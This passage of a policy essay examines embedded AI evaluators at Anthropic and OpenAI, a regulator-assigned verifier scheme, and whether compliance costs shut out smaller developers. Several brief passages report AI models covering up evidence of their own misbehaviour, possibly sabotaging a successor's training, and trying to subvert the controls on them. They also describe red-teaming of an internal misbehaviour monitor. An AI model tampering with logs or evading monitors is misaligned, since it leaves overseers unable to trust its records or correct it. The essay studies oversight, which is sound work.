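The timing of tests matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious harm inside the company before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

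A test of the model also can't assess the developer's own monitoring. In October 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

These records are useful only if they are complete. METR warned in October that models were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems. An evaluator therefore has to check that the model couldn't edit its own records.

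### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access in October 2026. Six of them use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

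That right to redact mattered in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made the cuts, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

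METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, but nobody outside the two organisations can find out.

Earlier reviews involved less access and fewer important redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report. In a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). As evaluators get more access, the public may have to take more of their reasoning on trust, which makes their independence more important.

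In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with the consultancy Accenture is harder to reconcile with that standard. Accenture will embed evaluators at Anthropic, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly and that Accenture is already its largest customer for Claude Code, a coding tool.

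Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture could afford to lose that, but the loss might matter more to the specialist unit doing the evaluations, and Accenture's other staff rely on Anthropic's product. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

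METR is further from Anthropic commercially, but critics doubt its independence too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August could help it hire more people, but only a law could give it authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

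### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

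Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its review of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on the review. They will see many records from earlier training and test runs, along with the unedited reasoning of a few models, but Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to what an employee can see. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. It provides computing power and workspace but pays no fee.

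Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A test before public release would miss those models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with influence will read them, but nobody in government is required to read them.

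Apollo's terms restrict a different kind of evidence, employees' statements, which Apollo can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) don't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

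Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the programme fulfils the voluntary White House accord, whose signatories pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the company can largely decide for itself what counts as keeping that pledge.

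Companies have good reasons for some restrictions on evaluators. OpenAI wants time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Publishing a way around a safeguard before it is fixed would help attackers. Outside testing also carries risks because some evaluators work on models with weaker safeguards than the public version (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

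A company can influence an evaluator without paying it a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An individual evaluator might also hope for a job at the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address part of this problem.

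### A design based on Gujarat's

The auditors who became more honest in Gujarat were still private firms. Lawmakers can therefore give developers the private verifiers they prefer, as long as developers don't choose or pay them. A law could require that verifiers are paid from a common fund, assigned by a regulator, subject to repeat checks and at risk of losing their licence. Verifiers would need access to training records and to information about how developers use their models internally, and would report to a regulator with the power to act.

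Suppose five developers each train two frontier models a year, and each assessment costs $10 million. If the regulator also pays $5 million each to repeat half of the assessments, the fund needs $125 million a year, or $25 million from each developer. That is an eighth of what Anthropic expects to invest each year alongside Accenture, and far less than the $300 million that a thirty-day delay cost in the earlier example. The fee for each assessment has to be high enough to cover thorough work. In Gujarat, the usual price was well below the cost of a proper audit, and auditors apparently often skipped some of the measurements.

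The regulator would pick a verifier at random from those with the right skills and keep it in place for perhaps two years, since a new team needs months to learn a developer's systems. A developer could object to a person with a conflict of interest or a security problem, but would have to give the regulator evidence. Developers would lose control over who sees their secrets, though they have already given up a little of it by letting METR work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But there are few qualified evaluators today, and choosing among three or four would add little randomness.

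A second team would repeat the check on the same saved versions of a model and a fresh sample of the same records. This is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, where two engineers should get nearly the same number. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Two honest verifiers could therefore disagree, so the regulator should punish skipped work and concealed findings rather than unusual judgements.

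The regulator could also test verifiers by planting problems for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, or add records of misbehaviour to a sample the verifier reviews. This would test the verifier's skill as well as its honesty, which matters while the science of AI evaluation is young. Huo (2026) reports doubts about both skill and honesty in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

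**Loss of licence.** Suppose a licence is worth $60 million to a verifier in future profits, and a repeat check catches a false report half the time. If the regulator repeats half of all assessments, a false report has a 25% chance of costing the verifier its licence, an expected loss of $15 million. A developer's secret offer of $10 million in consulting work for a clean report would not be enough to tempt the verifier. If the regulator repeated only one assessment in five, as in Gujarat, the expected loss would fall to $6 million and the same offer would be enough. With only ten assessments a year, a regulator can afford to repeat half of them.

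The threat is less credible when verifiers are scarce. American prosecutors faced this difficulty after the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, left only four large accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade tax, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial that might have destroyed it. An AI regulator would need smaller penalties that it was willing to use, such as withholding a fee, removing a team or reducing a verifier's future assignments.

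| Part of the design | Main cost to developers | What they have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | A levy, and no financial hold over verifiers | Anthropic says it prefers pooled or government funding, but pays Accenture itself |
| Assignment by a regulator | Control over who sees their secrets | No public offer from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenAI approves each of Transluce's staff |
| Access to training records and internal use | Staff time and a higher risk of leaks | Both grant some access voluntarily |
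| Repeat checks | A second team inside the company | No commitment, though OpenAI has admitted four evaluators with different subjects |
| Loss of licence | Fewer lenient verifiers, and possible delays if one loses its licence | Amodei's proposals include licensed testers, but Anthropic's leaked draft let evaluators certify themselves |

Developers have moved least towards accepting assigned verifiers, and the rest of the design would be much weaker without assignment. Lawmakers could make assignment easier to accept by protecting secrets more strictly. They could require verifiers to work only on the developer's own machines, bar them from working for a rival for a year afterwards, and make leaks a crime. In the United States, bank examiners can already be imprisoned for up to a year for disclosing a bank's borrowers without permission. Such protection would do the public little harm, as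 long as it covered trade secrets and didn't stop a verifier from reporting a danger to the regulator.

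## Do the rules shut out newcomers?

The verification scheme in the last example charged each of five developers $25 million a year. An established company can pay that easily, but a startup may not be able to. Terms that incumbents accept could therefore also protect them from competition. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies behind the frontier. Whether a law spares them depends mostly on how lawmakers define the companies it covers.

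### How a fixed cost favours size

A compliance cost is fixed if it doesn't grow with a company's revenue. Suppose every developer must spend $20 million a year on security, tests and reports. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If both would otherwise make a profit of 15% of revenue, the large company still makes 14.8%, while the small one loses $5 million a year. The small company would need revenue of about $133 million to break even.

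Delay can hurt a newcomer more than paperwork does. A large developer loses more money than a startup when it holds back a model, but it can keep selling its current one. A startup waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell. If it has $600 million in cash and spends $50 million a month, a 90-day wait uses up a quarter of its cash.

### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers can spare small companies by setting a threshold, but one based only on training compute doesn't depend on a company's size. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objects to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In October he predicted that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety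 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about any fixed threshold, because more companies can afford to cross it as computing power gets cheaper.

A second condition, based on the developer's revenue or spending, can solve much of this problem. Anthropic's June framework would cover a model above 10²⁵ operations only if its developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act also reserved its heavier duties for companies above set levels of revenue and spending. Trahan released an updated bill in November with a federal floor on AI legislation, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

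Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In 2024 it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models in its family reason before answering and do better with more time to think, but a threshold based on training doesn't count the computing power they use to do this.

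Even training compute is hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and they restart training runs that fail. A law has to specify whether the compute used for either counts towards the total, and a developer near the threshold will favour whichever answer keeps it below.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending by the leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would need to update the threshold less often. The high threshold would also spare startups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the frontier.

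A company-based rule can cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method. It also removes the need to define when a model becomes a new one, a need that caused the gap in the European Commission's guidelines. The developer would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in new or updated models. It might try to escape the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

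Four hypothetical developers show how much depends on the choice of threshold.

| Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | AI research over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: $10 billion revenue, $8 billion research, 10²⁷ operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded newcomer: no revenue, $3 billion research, 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Missed | Covered |
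| Startup: $100 million revenue, $300 million research, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Virus-modelling firm: $20 million revenue, $15 million research, 10²⁴ operations | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Revenue is the worst measure on its own, since a developer can build a dangerous model before selling anything. None of the three thresholds covers the virus-modelling firm, even if its model could help someone design a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based rule would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those developers.

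An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, tried to cover some newcomers. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, the bill would have applied to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations if its developer expected it to perform as well as 2024 models above that threshold. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. By 2027, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using only 1.25 × 10²⁵. The bill would cover the new model because of its expected performance, even though it falls below the compute threshold.

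A developer could claim an exemption from that bill's main duties by explaining to the state why its model couldn't cause massive harm. Under any rule of this kind, developers may avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under the law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by requiring a short standard test from every developer above a much lower threshold, or from anyone who trains a model on data about dangerous viruses.

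### What Europe's privacy law did to small suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied case of a broad technology rule that may have favoured large companies. Since 25 May 2018 it has restricted what companies can do with personal data, and companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of global revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of available apps left when GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

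The new apps that were never built may matter more than the existing ones that left. Most of the apps that left had few users. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns, and will drop it if compliance costs more than it is worth, but the developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. A developer that expects €12,000 in revenue from an app that costs €10,000 to build will go ahead, but not if compliance adds €3,000, even though the app might have become a hit. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as large a percentage as the number of all new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%.

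They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers that had gone out of business couldn't answer, so the survey may understate the effect.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the claim about apps leaving. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time, and nearly 117,000 disappeared on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, much the same as before it. The researchers conclude that the study mostly measured Google's clean-up.

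That objection is persuasive for the apps that left, but less so for new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's policy can't explain. The fall began before the privacy law took effect in May 2018, as would be expected if developers anticipated it. But a maturing market could have produced the same pattern, and there was no good comparison group because the law applies to any developer with European users. The law probably discouraged some new apps, but the study doesn't establish that it halved their number.

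The effect on concentration seems to have been real but mostly brief. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018, they visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

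One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year.

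Johnson and colleagues can't fully explain the recovery. The use of suppliers had been growing for years, which may have hidden a lasting effect. Regulators also didn't fine websites for breaking the rules on tracking until the end of 2020, so many sites may have decided they could safely ignore the law. A well-enforced law might have increased concentration for longer.

These studies are an imperfect guide to frontier AI because the cost of computing already keeps most companies out. Before the privacy law, developers launched about 200,000 new apps a quarter on Google's store, and many were cheap to make. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI, where a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If a newcomer spends $1 billion on its first model, $20 million of compliance would add 2%, which is unlikely to deter investors willing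 to pay the $1 billion.

App developers have more in common with the many small businesses that adapt existing AI models. Few of these businesses could afford $20 million, and nobody can predict which will succeed. Applying frontier duties to them could keep many useful products from being built. The privacy law also reduced some app developers' income from targeted advertising, whereas a testing rule mainly adds costs.

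The study of suppliers may be more relevant to AI because it examined business customers' choices. A hospital that wants an AI system might prefer a large developer with a safety certificate to a small developer without one. The small developer could then lose the sale even if the law exempted it from certification.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

If safety rules keep some developers out, that might not be bad for safety. A regulator with 60 expert evaluators could place 12 in each of five companies, but only three in each of 20.

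Companies may also take more care when there are fewer of them. In the earlier example of two rival developers, a company that rushed caused $200 million a year of expected accident losses across the industry and bore half of them. With ten equal companies, the one that rushed would bear only $20 million, less than the $50 million it saved by not testing. A monopolist would bear the whole $200 million. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman similarly found in *Racing to the Precipice*, a theoretical model from 2013, that extra development teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

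But two companies are enough for a race, as in the earlier example. Without a rule, the race would stop only if one developer had no close rival or a big enough lead to take time for safety work.

A small group of developers would also have more political power. They could agree on a lobbying position more easily, and the government would find it harder to punish any of them. If two companies each ran the AI systems in half the country's hospitals and offices, suspending one company's models could disrupt half of them. With ten equal companies, it would affect a tenth, and a security flaw in one company's model would also do less damage.

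Officials would depend more on what those few companies told them and have fewer ways to check it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the public already relies on large developers to understand the risks of advanced AI, and expect this to continue even under strong regulation. The companies' own proposals leave officials with much to work out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's framework describes preemption in much more detail than its thresholds, measurement methods or assessors.

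Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer depends on how well the government can enforce a rule. If it can't make close rivals test their models, each newcomer at the frontier is another company with a reason to rush. An enforceable rule removes much of that reason, and the main advantage of having few developers is then cheaper supervision. Suppose each company needs a team of 12 evaluators, which costs $6 million a year. Supervising 20 companies instead of five would cost another $90 million a year, which is probably a small price for depending less on a few companies. However, even with that money, the government couldn't quickly find 180 more qualified evaluators.

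### Ways to keep the market open

Small developers also have interests of their own, so a startup's claim that it can't afford a safety test deserves as much scrutiny as an incumbent's claim that every developer can afford one. In October, AI founders and venture capitalists welcomed the White House's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

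Lighter duties for smaller developers are the simplest remedy. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying the FRONTIER Act to research spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. But a single threshold penalizes companies for growing past it. If a duty that costs $20 million to meet starts at $500 million of revenue, a company with $499 million would lose money by selling another $2 million of services. Lawmakers could phase in the duties at several revenue levels, or give a company a year to prepare after it crosses the threshold.

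This approach works for paperwork and general audits. It would be dangerous for a model that can help someone make a weapon, because the harm doesn't depend on the developer's size. If a test reveals such an ability, even a small developer should have to meet the full safety and security duties for that model.

**Publicly funded testing** could make those duties affordable. Suppose the government tests the models of the two companies in the first example, at $20 million each, and recovers the $40 million through a levy on revenue. Each company would pay about 0.4% of its revenue, which is $39.6 million for the large company and $400,000 for the small one. The large company would pay nearly twice as much as before, so it might want a bigger concession in return for its support. The levy should cover one full assessment of each model, and the developer should pay for any repeat after a failure.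 Otherwise, a developer could submit unfinished models and have the public testers find the faults for free.

**Reserved permits** matter only if the government limits training compute. Congress held back about 2.8% of the acid rain permits for auctions and direct sales, partly so that new power producers could get them. For AI, a reserve that small could be useless. If the yearly limit were 10²⁸ operations, the reserve would be 2.8 × 10²⁶, about a quarter of what it takes to train one leading model. A newcomer would need 10% of the limit. The government would also have to stop newcomers from selling reserved permits to incumbents and hold newcomers to the same safety standards.

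**Opening roles to newcomers** would prevent incumbents from controlling the system that checks everyone. If developers help write the standards, lawmakers could reserve some seats for small companies and for businesses that use AI. Any firm that showed it was competent and independent could apply to be a verifier, even without a long record or a large staff. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract specialised work while staying responsible for the result. A small team of biologists could then assess one danger without hiring experts on the others. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry.

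Certification should be open to small developers, even when the law exempts them. A startup that passed the same test as OpenAI could then show a hospital the same certificate. If the levy covered the cost of the test, the startup could compete for cautious customers while still small.
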